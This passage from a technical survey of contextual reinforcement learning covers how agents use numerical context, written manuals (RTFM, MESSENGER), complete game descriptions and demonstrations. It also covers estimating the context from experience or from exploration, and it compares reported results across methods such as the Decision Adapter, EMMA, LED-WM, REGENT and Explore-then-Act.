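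Their main test environment resembles the cart example. The agent has to keep a number x close to zero for 200 steps, and earns up to one point per step. In the simplest version, x changes at a rate of c₀a, so the sign of c₀ determines which way an action pushes x. The agents trained on c₀ values of −5, −1, 1 and 5, and the researchers tested them on 201 values from −10 to 10. The blind policy failed, while the Decision Adapter averaged about 190 out of 200 and did best of the agents outside the training range. When all the training and test values were positive, so that the same action worked in every context, the blind policy was only slightly worse than the one with an appended context.

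In a harder version, x changes at a rate of c₀a + c₁a², where c₀ and c₁ are the context variables and the action a is a complex number, so that its square can be negative. The agents trained in 16 contexts with coefficients between −5 and 5, and were again tested on coefficients from −10 to 10. The average scores were 159 for the Decision Adapter, 109 for the appended context, 85 for cGate and 60 for FLAP. The training range covers only about a quarter of the test range, so these averages mostly measure performance outside it. In the training contexts, cGate and FLAP were nearly perfect.

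The Decision Adapter's advantage was largest far from the training data. When c₁ was −5 or 5, the edges of the training range, the Decision Adapter averaged 177 and 178 points, compared with 162 at both for the appended context. At −10 and 10, it averaged 141 and 126, compared with 29 and 34.

The ability to multiply does not fully explain these results, because cGate and FLAP can both represent the policy −x/g exactly but did worse than appending the context in the harder version. Adding a module is not enough either, since the adapter performed much worse when Beukman and colleagues gave it the context as an ordinary input instead of using the context to generate its weights. The adapter worked well in the middle of the network but badly at the very start or end.

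The Decision Adapter still needs varied training. When the training coefficients were all −1, 0 or 1, its average score fell from 123 after 50,000 steps to 65 after 300,000, because it overfitted to the narrow range. It is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs. The researchers normally divide each context value by the largest one in training, and being off by a factor of two or three in this divisor did little harm. But when they trained CartPole agents with a very light pole and tested them with poles up to 100 times heavier, the Decision Adapter did worse than a blind policy, and the policy with an appended context failed to generalise at all. Both did much better with a larger divisor.

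### Irrelevant numbers in the summary

A designer who doesn't know which quantities matter may include some that have no effect. To test the effect of this, Beukman and colleagues added 1, 20 or 100 irrelevant numbers to the context in CartPole. These numbers were always 1 in training and 0 in testing.

Adding one irrelevant number made little difference. With 20 or 100, the appended-context and cGate policies got much worse, while the Decision Adapter remained fairly stable. Even with 100, it did much better than the appended-context policy did with 20. The results were similar for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that was trained with masses of 5, 35 and 75 and tested with masses from 0.5 to 100.

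The first-layer formula shows how irrelevant numbers can do this damage. An input that is always 1 adds its weight to a unit, just as the constant b is added, so training need not keep that weight at zero. When 100 such inputs change to 0, each unit loses the sum of 100 weights. Beukman and colleagues did not establish why the Decision Adapter is less affected. It may be because the irrelevant numbers can affect the policy only through the small inserted module.

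The Decision Adapter's robustness is mainly useful when irrelevant parts of the summary will look different in deployment. In further tests, the irrelevant numbers varied randomly from episode to episode, and the Decision Adapter kept its advantage when their average changed from 1 in training to 0 in testing. When the average stayed the same, the differences between designs were usually much smaller. In CartPole, however, 100 random numbers centred on zero still did a lot of harm to the other two designs and made the Decision Adapter's training less reliable.

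### Context in a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model and train their policy on episodes that the model imagines. This gives the context a second use, since it can improve the predictions as well as the choice of action. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, added context to Dreamer, a well-known algorithm of this type. Dreamer represents the situation at time t by a memory h_t and a second part z_t, which it infers from the latest observation o_t. In the modified version, the main steps are:

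- update the memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)
- infer the rest of the state from the observation: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t)
- predict the observation: ô_t ~ p(ô_t | h_t, z_t, c)
- choose an action: a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t, c)

The model also uses c to predict rewards and whether the episode will continue.

If the context c is instead appended to the observation, the model has to carry c forward in its own state during an imagined episode, because there are no real observations after the episode begins. If the state loses this information, the model's predictions drift towards the wrong environment, and the policy also loses access to the context.

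Prasanna and colleagues tested these designs on CartPole and a simulated walking robot, with either numerical observations or camera images. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as an expert trained for a similar context, and 0 means it performed as well as random actions. When the observations were images and the pole length varied, all three designs trained on varied contexts scored 1.000 inside the training range. The table gives some of their scores outside that range.

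| Task and what varied | Context hidden | Context appended | Context in world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images: pole length | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| CartPole from images: pole length and gravity | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker from numbers: actuator strength | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker from images: actuator strength | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Walker from numbers: actuator strength and gravity | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |

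Putting the context in the world model was best on average across the tests, but in the last row the agent without any context did best. In CartPole, the world-model design had a large relative gain but still scored far below an expert. An agent trained with only the usual pole length scored 0.059 in the first of these tests, so most of the improvement the designs shared in that test came from training with varied pole lengths.

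The researchers also looked at the images the models generated. When the pole was longer than any in training, the model with built-in context tried to draw the extra length, while the one with appended context drew the longest pole it had trained on. They then gave the first model an image of one pole but the length of another, and the pole in its reconstruction changed accordingly. This suggests that the model had learned how the number relates to the pole's length, at least for its predictions, but the evidence comes from a few images and doesn't measure how well the agent acts.

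### More recent designs

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* (2026) combines generated weights with a learned model of the dynamics. One hypernetwork generates the weights of a small adapter that the dynamics model, the policy and the network that estimates future reward all share. Only errors in predicting the next state, not rewards, train the hypernetwork. In the cart example, the next position is x + ga, so the dynamics model can predict it only if the hypernetwork distinguishes the two wirings, even if the policy does not yet use the difference.

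The method estimates the context from recent experience, yet in unseen contexts it did better on average than methods that received the true context. It beat appending the true context by 11.5% and the Decision Adapter by 4.6%. It also beat context-blind domain randomisation by 58.1%. However, the same researchers designed the benchmark, basing it on changes such as reversed motors and swapped controls. Most of its environments require incompatible actions in different contexts, which favours generated weights. The gain over the Decision Adapter is small, and it cannot be credited to the shared hypernetwork alone, because the researchers found that normalising and randomly masking the inputs also contributed.

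More flexible designs do not always perform better. *PC3D* (2026) studies teams of agents that must cooperate when the team's membership changes. In two benchmarks, using the context to rescale and shift the policy's features worked better than using a hypernetwork to adjust its final layer. The paper suggests that the hypernetwork may have had too few constraints.

Another option is to train more than one policy. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single network has limited capacity, and that learning some tasks can make it worse at others. Its method trains one general policy, then fine-tunes several copies on different groups of contexts. As training proceeds, it predicts how much each copy would gain from more training, and divides a fixed training budget among the copies to cover as many contexts as possible. This covered more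 contexts than simpler ways of dividing the budget. A context counts as covered if at least one copy does well enough in it, so the right copy still has to be chosen in deployment, and a summary could be used to choose it.

### Contexts that change

Biedenkapp objects that existing work mostly treats context as "monolithic" and "static", and he wants it to include quantities that change. He distinguishes allogenic context, which the environment imposes (such as gravity or the weight of a payload), from autogenic context, which arises from the agent's own behaviour or internal state (such as wear on a robot's joints or the charge in its battery).

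Allogenic context usually stays constant for long periods, then may change abruptly, as when a delivery robot moves from pavement to grass. Autogenic context tends to drift during an episode, more slowly than the observations but often enough to affect decisions. Whether something is allogenic or autogenic depends on the situation. Other robots' behaviour is allogenic context for our robot if they follow a fixed plan, but autogenic if they react to what our robot does.

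This distinction affects the designs above. A policy with an appended context can receive a new value at each step, although it may never have learned how to respond to a change. A hypernetwork that generates weights once per episode would have to generate them again when the context changes. A world model needs a larger change. It would have to predict the context as well as the state, because a policy that trains on imagined episodes in which c stays fixed cannot learn that driving fast will drain the battery. Biedenkapp's paper proposes research directions and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much performance current methods lose by ignoring the distinction.

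He also argues that context should include more than physical quantities. A robot may have a role in a team or a limited supply of water, and a self-driving car that leaves Germany has to obey different traffic rules. Rules about who should give way to whom are harder to put into a list of numbers than a speed limit is.

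## How does an agent learn to act on a written description?

A written description can state rules that don't fit easily into a list of numbers, but it is harder to use. The numbers in a list always come in the same order, so a network can learn what each position means. In a text, the important sentence can appear anywhere, and the same thing may be called a "jet" in one game and an "airliner" in the next. The agent has to find the sentence that matters, connect it to something it can see, and act on it. Researchers have mostly studied this in small grid games, where they can control exactly what is new in the test games.

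### Read to Fight Monsters

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game, Read to Fight Monsters, whose rules change in every episode, because an agent that always plays by the same rules doesn't need to read them. A program randomly assigns monsters to teams and weapons to the monsters they defeat, then writes a document that states these rules in random order. There are more than two million possible sets of rules, and the test games use assignments that never occur in training, so memorising the rules of particular games does not help.

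In one game, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. According to the document, goblins belong to the Order of the Forest, and fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. So the agent should pick up the sword, avoid the bat and attack the goblin. It earns 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

The agent needs all three inputs to work this out. The goal names a team but no monster, the document lists many monsters and weapons that are absent from this game, and the grid doesn't show who belongs to which team. The model that Zhong and colleagues built, txt2π, combines the inputs as follows:

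1. It compresses the goal into a list of numbers and uses this to pick out relevant parts of the document, such as the sentence about the Order of the Forest. It does this by attention, a calculation that gives each part of an input a weight according to its relevance.
2. It summarises what is on the grid and uses this summary to weight the document again, which can pick out the words about goblins or fire.
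3. It uses the text to adjust its features of the grid, and the grid to adjust its features of the text.
4. It repeats the second and third steps through five layers, so what it finds in one layer can guide its reading in the next. The last layer's output determines the action.

In the third step, the network computes γ and β from the text and uses them to change a grid feature x to (1 + γ)x + β. Multiplication lets the same observation have different effects on the action, as with the cart whose motor might be wired backwards. For example, the agent can move towards a sword in one game and not in another.

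In the simplest version of the game, with a small grid, stationary monsters and simple rules, txt2π won 83% of games with unseen rules and 84% of training games. An earlier design, in which the text adjusts the grid features but not the reverse, won 49% of each. Removing any one of three components from txt2π also reduced its win rate to about 49%. These weakened agents often picked up an item at random and then attacked the right monster, which works about half the time.

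The full version has a larger grid, moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied sentences. Zhong and colleagues had to train the agent on a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult versions. The agent then won 61% of training games and 43% of games with unseen rules, while people can solve the game consistently.

### Connecting words to symbols

Read to Fight Monsters makes it easy to match a monster to its description, because the square that contains a goblin holds the same word, "goblin", that the document uses. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) removed this help in their game, MESSENGER, which they describe in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

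In MESSENGER, the agent is a courier on a 10 by 10 grid. One entity, a character or object, carries a message, another is the goal, and a third is an enemy. The agent earns 0.5 for collecting the message and 1 for delivering it to the goal, so the highest score is 1.5. If it touches the enemy, or reaches the goal without the message, it receives −1 and the game ends. A manual describes each entity's role and, in the harder stages, how it moves. But the agent sees the entities only as arbitrary symbols, and at first nothing connects the word "plane" to the symbol for a plane.

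The agent has to learn this connection by playing. Suppose the mage has the message, according to the manual. If the agent touches an unfamiliar symbol and receives the message, that symbol must be the mage. For some entities, the agent could instead count which words and symbols tend to appear together. The designers prevented this for other entities by putting them in fixed groups. For example, the mage, the orb and the sword always appear together in training, so the word "mage" appears equally often with all three symbols.

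In the second-stage training games, a method based on counting won 85% of games where entities appeared in varied combinations, but only 22% of games where they appeared in fixed groups. EMMA, Hanjie and colleagues' model, won about 95% of both.

The game has three stages:

- In stage 1, three stationary entities stand two steps from the agent, which only has to go to the right one.
- In stage 2, the agent must collect and deliver the message while entities may move. Every training game has one entity that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stays still. Test games can have other combinations, such as three chasers.
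- In stage 3, there are five entities and six descriptions, one of which describes something absent from the game. Some entities look identical but have different roles. If a chasing mage is an enemy and a fleeing mage is the goal, the agent has to watch how they move.

Crowdworkers wrote the 5,316 descriptions, which contain many synonyms and some typing errors. Agents are tested on descriptions they have never read, and an entity that carries the message or is the goal in a test game never had that role in training.

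### One game, step by step

EMMA uses attention to find the description of each entity. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, adapted this idea for an agent called LED-WM, which also uses the entities' movements to find the right sentence. Suppose the manual for a stage 2 game contains these three facts:

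- The plane is flying away from the agent and has the message.
- The researcher stays still and is the goal.
- The ferry is chasing the agent and is an enemy.

LED-WM first records how each entity moves. At each step, it calculates the dot product of two unit vectors, one pointing from the agent to the entity and the other in the direction the entity just moved. The result is 1 if the entity moved directly away from the agent and −1 if it moved directly towards it. The plane is moving away, so its record contains numbers near 1, while the approaching ferry's record contains numbers near −1.

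For each entity i, a small network turns its symbol and its movement record into a query qᵢ, a list of 128 numbers that represents what to look for in the manual. A pretrained language model turns each sentence j into numbers, from which LED-WM computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The key helps to match the sentence to an entity, and the value carries what the agent needs to know about that entity. The weight of sentence j for entity i is

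wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d = 128 and the sum runs over all the sentences. The result for the entity is the weighted average of the values, eᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

For example, suppose the plane's scaled scores, q · k / √d, are 4 for the sentence about the plane and 0 for the other two. The weights are then about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the plane's result is almost entirely the value of the sentence about it. After successful training, this value represents something like "has the message".

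LED-WM then puts each result in the entity's square on the grid. The plane's symbol becomes a list of numbers that means roughly "message here", the researcher's becomes "goal here", and the ferry's becomes "enemy here". The rest of the agent can learn a single rule for all games, which is to go to the message, then to the goal, and avoid the enemy. If a new manual makes the plane the enemy, the numbers in its square change and the same rule still works.

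Unlike LED-WM, EMMA makes its queries from the symbols alone and observes movement by stacking the grids from the last three steps. EMMA learns its policy directly from rewards, while LED-WM learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes that this model generates. Both use pretrained language models to encode the text, which probably helps with synonyms. In stage 2, EMMA still won 75% of unseen games when the manuals used synonyms absent from training.

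EMMA is less good at inferring what the manual doesn't state. When Hanjie and colleagues deleted one of the three sentences, its win rate in unseen stage 2 games fell to 33%. A person could have worked out the missing role by elimination, because each game has exactly one entity in each role.

### How an agent can skip the manual

If the dog is the goal in every training game where it appears, an agent can ignore the manual, just as the robot could ignore its summary when a green light always marked the exit. In MESSENGER, however, an entity can have different roles in different training games, though there are only 44 of these games and some pairings of entity and role never occur. Hanjie and colleagues found that several models overfitted to the pairings in their training games. One of them, txt2π, won 94% of training games in stage 2 but only 0.3% of unseen ones. An agent that acts at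 random wins 2.1%, so txt2π may have been following the old roles rather than just failing to understand the new ones.

EMMA's attention step makes this shortcut harder to learn, because the policy no longer receives the symbols themselves. However, it can still receive information about identity. The sentence about the dog contains the word "dog" as well as the dog's role, and both can affect the numbers the agent puts on the grid. The policy can then learn to treat dogs as goals.

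Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, designed a method, CRL, that penalises this leak. CRL replaces each entity e on the grid with a "concept" c, a list of numbers computed from the entity and the text. The penalty is an estimate of the mutual information between them,

I(e; c) = E[ log ( p(e, c) / (p(e)p(c)) ) ],

which measures how much the concept reveals about the entity. If a dog and a mage are equally common and their concepts always reveal which is which, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the concept reveals only the role, and both animals and mages have each role equally often, it is zero.

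CRL cannot calculate this quantity exactly, so it trains another network to predict concepts from entities. The penalty is high when this network predicts an entity's own concept much better than it predicts concepts taken from other entities. A further penalty limits how much of the text the concept retains, which discourages irrelevant detail. Training minimises

L = L_RL + α₁L_entity + α₂L_text,

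where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In stage 2, CRL won 76% of unseen games, compared with 45% for EMMA trained from scratch, although both won over 95% of training games. Without the penalties, CRL generalised about as well as earlier methods, so the penalties seem to account for most of the improvement. But the method still needs varied training games. If the dog were the goal in every training game, a concept that contained only its role would still reveal something about its identity, so the penalty would discourage the right answer as well as the shortcut.

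A curriculum also helps. When Hanjie and colleagues trained EMMA on stage 1 first, it won 85% of unseen stage 2 games, more than CRL won without a curriculum. They reported that EMMA could not learn stage 2 at all from scratch, but Peng and colleagues trained it from scratch to win 96% of training games. The results evidently depend a lot on the details of training.

### Win rates in unseen games

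LED-WM builds on the Dreamer algorithm, as does an earlier agent called Dynalang. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, designed Dynalang to learn from language by predicting what will happen next. They argue that a sentence often has no direct connection to the best action. If someone says they have put the bowls away, a robot cleaning up should move on to something else, while one setting the table should open the cupboard. But in both cases, the sentence helps the robot predict where the bowls are.

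Dynalang receives one piece of text, about a word long, with each image. In a simulated home, it did better when given hints, such as where objects were and how to open the bins, while a comparable agent without a world model did worse as the hints became more varied. Dynalang also learned the training games of MESSENGER better than EMMA did, including those in stage 3. Lin and colleagues did not report its performance in unseen MESSENGER games, so Nguyen and Lee retrained it and tested it on them. The table gives percentage win rates in unseen games, with comparisons from Hanjie and colleagues. S2-dev is a version of stage 2 in which test games always have one chaser, one fleer and one stationary entity, as in training.

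| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | S2-dev | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.8 | 2.1 | – | 1.6 |
| Dynalang | near 0 | near 0 | – | near 0 |
| EMMA, with curriculum | 85 | 85 | – | 10 |
| CRL | 88 | 76 | – | 32 |
| LED-WM | 100 | 51.6 | 96.6 | 35.0 |
| Model told which sentence describes which entity | 97 | 87 | – | 80 |
| Expert human players | 98 | 98 | – | 84 |

Nguyen and Lee give Dynalang's win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 without stating the units. If these are fractions, Dynalang won 3 or 4% of games, about the same as random actions. If they are percentages, it did even worse. Nguyen and Lee also list EMMA with a curriculum at 88%, 95% and 22%, but these are its win rates in training games, so the table uses the test results that Hanjie and colleagues reported.

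Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang fails because it has no explicit step for matching sentences to entities. LED-WM's success supports this, but the two agents differ in other ways. For example, LED-WM does not learn to reconstruct its observations, because Nguyen and Lee found that reconstruction made its policy generalise less well. LED-WM also gives rare outcomes more weight in training.

LED-WM's most informative result is that it wins 96.6% of games in S2-dev but 51.6% in stage 2. Nguyen and Lee suggest that CRL does better in stage 2 because it counters biases in the training data, including links between entities and roles. But entities also have new roles in S2-dev, where LED-WM rarely fails to win, so these links are probably not the main reason it does worse in stage 2.

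A more likely cause is a different shortcut, matching sentences to entities by movement alone. In stage 2 training games, exactly one entity chases, one flees and one stays still, so LED-WM can do this without ever learning which symbol is the plane. The shortcut still works in S2-dev, but it fails in a game with three chasers, where all three sentences describe the same movement. EMMA cannot take this shortcut in the same way because its queries contain only the symbol. Nguyen and Lee did not test this explanation, but removing movement from LED-WM's queries would be an easy way to do so.

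Stage 3 is instead difficult mostly because EMMA has to work out which sentence describes which of two identical mages, rather than because the game is hard to play. A model given the correct matches wins 80% of unseen games, close to the human rate of 84%, while EMMA has to find the matches itself and wins only 10%. LED-WM keeps movement records to help with the matching, but it wins 35%, only slightly more than CRL's 32%.

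### New combinations and imagined games

In stage 2, several things can be new at once. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, made a version called MESSENGER-WM that separates them. Its training games include varied combinations of movements, and it has three sets of test games:

- NewCombo has three entities that never appeared together in training, each with a familiar role and movement.
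- NewAttr has familiar groups of entities, but each entity has a new role, a new movement or a new pairing of the two.
- NewAll has both kinds of novelty.

Zhang and colleagues first tested world models. Their model, EMMA-LWM, uses EMMA's attention step and learns from 100,000 recorded games. They compared it with a version that received no text and with a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In NewAll games, 70% of the non-zero rewards that EMMA-LWM predicted were correct, compared with 50% for the standard Transformer and 15% for the model without text. In one game, a whale carried the message, but the model without text wrongly treated it as an enemy because whales had usually been enemies in training.

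They then used the world models to train policies for the test games without letting the agents play them. Instead, the agents practised in games that the model imagined from the manual, with help from a simulated expert. Nguyen and Lee trained LED-WM by letting it play the training games, and tested it with no expert. The average scores, out of a possible 1.5, were:

| Agent and help from expert | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
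|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA-LWM, expert suggests actions | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies plans of a good expert | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies plans of a weaker expert | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| LED-WM, no expert | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

LED-WM did best on all three sets. When the entities' attributes were new, combining the entities in new ways made little further difference to its performance. These results also fit the explanation of its trouble in stage 2, because several entities can move in the same way in MESSENGER-WM's training games. Matching by movement alone therefore fails there too, and the agent has to learn the symbols. The comparison with EMMA-LWM is less clear, because one agent had an expert's help and the other had far more freedom to explore the training games.

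A world model that takes a written description as input also lets an agent practise for a new game before playing it. Nguyen and Lee gave LED-WM the manual and opening position of each test game and used it to simulate 60 attempts. If the average simulated score was too low, they trained the policy further on simulated games. The agent gets no experience of the real game, but the method is not quite zero-shot because the policy's weights change.

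The gains were small. In S2-dev, the average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451, though there was little room for improvement. In stage 3 it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, but the results after practice varied by about 0.12 between training runs, so the gain may be partly due to chance. Nguyen and Lee report no result for stage 2, where LED-WM had more room to improve than in S2-dev. Practice can only help if the model simulates the new game correctly. If it matches the wrong sentence to the ferry, the policy will be trained on the wrong game.

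Zhang and colleagues see another use for such models. If a robot learns all its tasks from one world model, a person could add the fact that the floor is slippery and retrain every policy in the corrected model, rather than collect new data for each task. The robot could also show people its plan before carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues simulated this only in MESSENGER-WM, where the model receives each entity's identity and position separately and does not have to find them in an image.

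### Descriptions complete enough to run

The manuals in MESSENGER leave out most of the rules. They identify the enemy, for example, but not that touching an enemy ends the game. The agent can learn this rule by playing because it is the same in every game. When Hanjie and colleagues added gold and a trap that the manual did not mention, EMMA needed further training to learn what these objects did.

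Soemers and colleagues want people to create environments by writing complete descriptions of them, either in a game description language such as Ludii's or in ordinary language. One of their reasons is that this would let more people use reinforcement learning. Someone with a new problem now usually needs an engineer to program a simulator of it. With a suitable description language, an expert would build the compiler once, and people with little programming experience could then describe many problems themselves.

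The same description could then serve as the agent's summary, so the user might not have to train anything. A program could also write new descriptions and compile them into games for the agent to practise on. Soemers and colleagues think this may be necessary, because even a collection of 1,059 board games leaves large gaps in the range of games Ludii's language can describe.

Policy networks usually have one output for each possible action, so their designers need a complete list of actions in advance. In the board game Hex, players may place a piece on any empty cell. A person can see that this means one action per cell, because the board never changes size, but no program can work this out for every game in Ludii's language. Networks for Ludii games therefore sometimes must use one output for several different moves. Simulators compiled from description languages also tend to be slower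 than those that engineers write directly, so training takes longer.

Ordinary language would be the easiest option for users, but it is often ambiguous or incomplete. For example, "noughts and crosses ends when a player gets three in a row" describes both the usual game, in which that player wins, and a variant in which that player loses. Soemers and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate the user's text into a description language, and the user could correct the translation before compiling it. The translation would have to state who wins, so the user could notice if the model had chosen the wrong rule.

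This only works if users can read the description language well enough to spot mistakes, including mistakes about rules that the language leaves implicit. A better language model would make fewer translation errors, but it would still have to guess at anything the user left out. Soemers and colleagues present a research agenda rather than an experiment, so it remains to be shown that agents generalise better from complete descriptions than from partial ones. Complete descriptions are also longer, and the agents in Read to Fight Monsters and MESSENGER already have trouble finding the right sentence among a few.

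## What can an agent do when no summary is supplied?

Many environments come without a description. Nobody measures the friction of every floor that a delivery robot will cross, and few websites have a manual. The agent can instead estimate the context from its recent experience, look up what an expert did in similar situations, or experiment before it starts its task.

### Estimating the context from recent experience

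System identification means working out how a system behaves from records of what went into it and what came out. Take the cart whose motor may be wired backwards, and suppose that a command a moves it by g·a plus some random noise. The agent does not know g. Zhu describes the usual method, least squares, which chooses the value that predicts the recorded movements with the smallest total squared error. For the cart, this value is

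ĝ = Σ aₜ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Σ aₜ².

If commands of 1, 2 and −1 move the cart by −0.9, −2.1 and 1.1, the estimate is −6.2/6, or about −1.03, so the motor is almost certainly wired backwards. A context-aware policy can then use the estimate in place of the true context.

An agent that never moves the cart learns nothing, because both sums are zero. Larger commands make the estimate more accurate because the noise matters less, but they also send the cart further in the wrong direction if the motor is wired backwards.

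A walking robot has too many unknown properties for such a simple formula. *RMA* (2021), short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains a network to make the estimate instead. The method has two training phases, both in simulation, which *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (2023) sets out clearly:

1. The simulator varies properties such as mass, drag and outside forces, and records their true values as a list e. One network, the encoder, compresses e into a shorter list z. The policy receives z along with the robot's state x and chooses an action, a = π(x, z). Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy.
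2. Another network, the estimator, receives only the robot's last few states and actions, and learns to output the same z. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator knows the right answer. Training alternates between collecting new experience and improving the estimator. This matters because a robot with a poor estimate may stumble into situations that a robot with the true z would rarely meet.

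On the real robot, nobody knows e, so the estimator replaces the encoder, while the policy stays the same. In the *RMA* experiments, the policy acted 100 times a second and the estimator ran 10 times a second, so the robot took about ten actions using each estimate.

The estimator needs to produce a z that leads to the right action, but it does not have to recover the robot's actual mass or the floor's friction. If a heavy load and a weak motor call for the same movements, z can be the same for both.

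Biedenkapp points out that an estimate from recent history describes a short stretch of time rather than a whole episode, so it can change when the robot steps from pavement onto grass. However, the estimator has only learned to recognise the kinds of variation the simulator included. It also cannot detect a property that has not yet affected the robot. Until a foot touches ice, the recent history is the same as on a dry floor.

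### Retrieving demonstrations

If someone has recorded an expert acting in the new environment, the agent can use those recordings. The simplest method is to find the recorded state most similar to the current one and repeat what the expert did there. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) call this Retrieve and Play in *REGENT*. It has no neural network policy and needs no training.

REGENT itself adds a policy that has learned to use such recordings. At each step, it does the following:

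1. It retrieves the 19 recorded states closest to the present state, with the expert's action in each and the reward just before it.
2. A transformer reads these in order of closeness, followed by the present state, and proposes an action.
3. REGENT mixes this proposal with the action from the closest recorded state. The copied action has weight w = e^(−10d), where d is the distance to that state on a scale from 0 to 1.

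The copied action gets all the weight when the match is exact, 37% at a distance of 0.1, and 5% at 0.3. Without this mixing, REGENT did no better than a random agent in unseen environments.

Sridhar and colleagues trained the transformer to imitate experts in 145 environments, with 100,000 recorded steps from each. The environments were 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, 52 Atari games, 39 small gridworlds with written goals, and 9 tasks in controlling simulated bodies. The unseen environments were five more robot-arm tasks, five more Atari games and two new bodies. REGENT's weights did not change during the tests, but unlike an ordinary zero-shot agent, it had expert recordings from each unseen environment.

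The main comparison is with JAT, an open-source reproduction of Gato, an agent that uses a single network for many tasks. JAT has 193 million parameters and REGENT has 139 million. The table gives average scores over the five robot-arm tasks and three of the Atari games, scaled so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Agent | Use of the new demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
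| JAT | None | 0.019 |
| JAT | Retrieves them | 0.165 |
| JAT with 5–10 times more training data | Best result from fine-tuning on them | 0.143 |
| New network | Trains on them from scratch | 0.004 |
| Retrieve and Play | Copies the closest action | 0.473 |
| REGENT | Retrieves them | 0.602 |
| REGENT | Retrieves them and fine-tunes on them | 0.633 |

JAT scored 0.019 without any information about the new environments, so that score is a poor comparison for REGENT. JAT with retrieval is a fairer comparison, and REGENT still scored more than three times as high. But most of this advantage does not require REGENT's training, since copying the closest action scored 0.473.

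The amount of data needed depends on the environment. Sridhar and colleagues used 25 to 100 demonstrations of each robot-arm task. REGENT averaged 0.61 on the five unseen tasks with 25 demonstrations and 0.83 with 100, which is about the same as it averaged on its training tasks. The Atari tests used about 11,000 to 28,000 recorded steps per game, taken from 3 to 16 complete playthroughs. With the most data, REGENT scored 0.86 in Ms. Pac-Man but 0.25 in Pong and 0.09 in Alien.

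In the Procgen video games, 2 to 20 demonstrations were enough for fairly good play. Sridhar and colleagues compared REGENT with MTT, a transformer almost three times as large that takes whole demonstrations as input. With four demonstrations, REGENT scored higher than MTT in all four games compared, and Retrieve and Play scored higher than MTT in three. MTT may have scored lower partly because its input grows so quickly that its designers stopped each game after 200 steps.

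The averages in the table leave out the hardest tests. All the methods struggled with the other two Atari games, which last about ten times as long as Pong. With the two new bodies, Retrieve and Play averaged 0.164 and REGENT averaged 0.008, so the transformer's training on other bodies made it do worse than plain copying. Fine-tuning raised REGENT's score to 0.171.

Sridhar and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert when the actions are discrete. Let D be the largest distance from any possible state to its closest recorded state, and H the number of steps in an episode. The shortfall is then at most

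min{ H, H²(1 − e^(−10D)) }.

This bound explains why more demonstrations help, since they leave fewer states far from any recording. But it guarantees very little in practice. In a 100-step episode, D must be below about 0.001 for the bound to be less than H, the most the agent could lose.

### Exploring before acting

An agent with no demonstrations can learn about its environment by experimenting. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that language-model agents tend to act on what they already believe before they have explored. Their method, Explore-then-Act, lets the agent take some steps in the environment before it receives a task. The agent then writes down what it has learned, in effect its own summary of the environment, and this text goes into its prompt when the task begins.

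Ye and colleagues measure exploration by coverage, the fraction of an environment's places, objects and possible actions that an agent discovers. They compile the full list of these from the simulator's internal records. They use coverage as a reward, so training favours attempts that discover more than other attempts in the same environment. For each exploration attempt, the agent also makes five attempts at ordinary tasks, with a reward for completing them.

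In one example, the agent spent 49 steps in a simulated bedroom picking things up, opening drawers and trying commands, and discovered 87% of the items on the list. It concluded that it could carry one object at a time, that it had to be next to a piece of furniture to take something from it, that it had to open drawers to see inside, and that "Nothing happens" meant a command was invalid. An agent trained only on tasks stopped after one step, having discovered nothing on the list, and wrote a general description of households that did not name the objects in the room.

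The two agents also had to cool a mug and put it on a coffee machine in a simulated kitchen. The first agent succeeded in 7 steps. The second had still failed after 100 steps, and spent the last five repeating the command to cool the mug when the agent was not at the fridge. The agents differed in their training as well as their summaries, so this example does not show how much the summary helped.

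The main experiments covered household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments in a simulated house and yard (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Training | Starts task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
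| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on both exploration and tasks raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points even when the agent did not explore before the task. Exploring first added another 2.3 points. Part of the benefit therefore comes from better behaviour during the task. In failed attempts, 25% of the agent's actions were repeats, compared with 63% for an agent trained only on tasks. The agent trained on both also recovered from errors more often.

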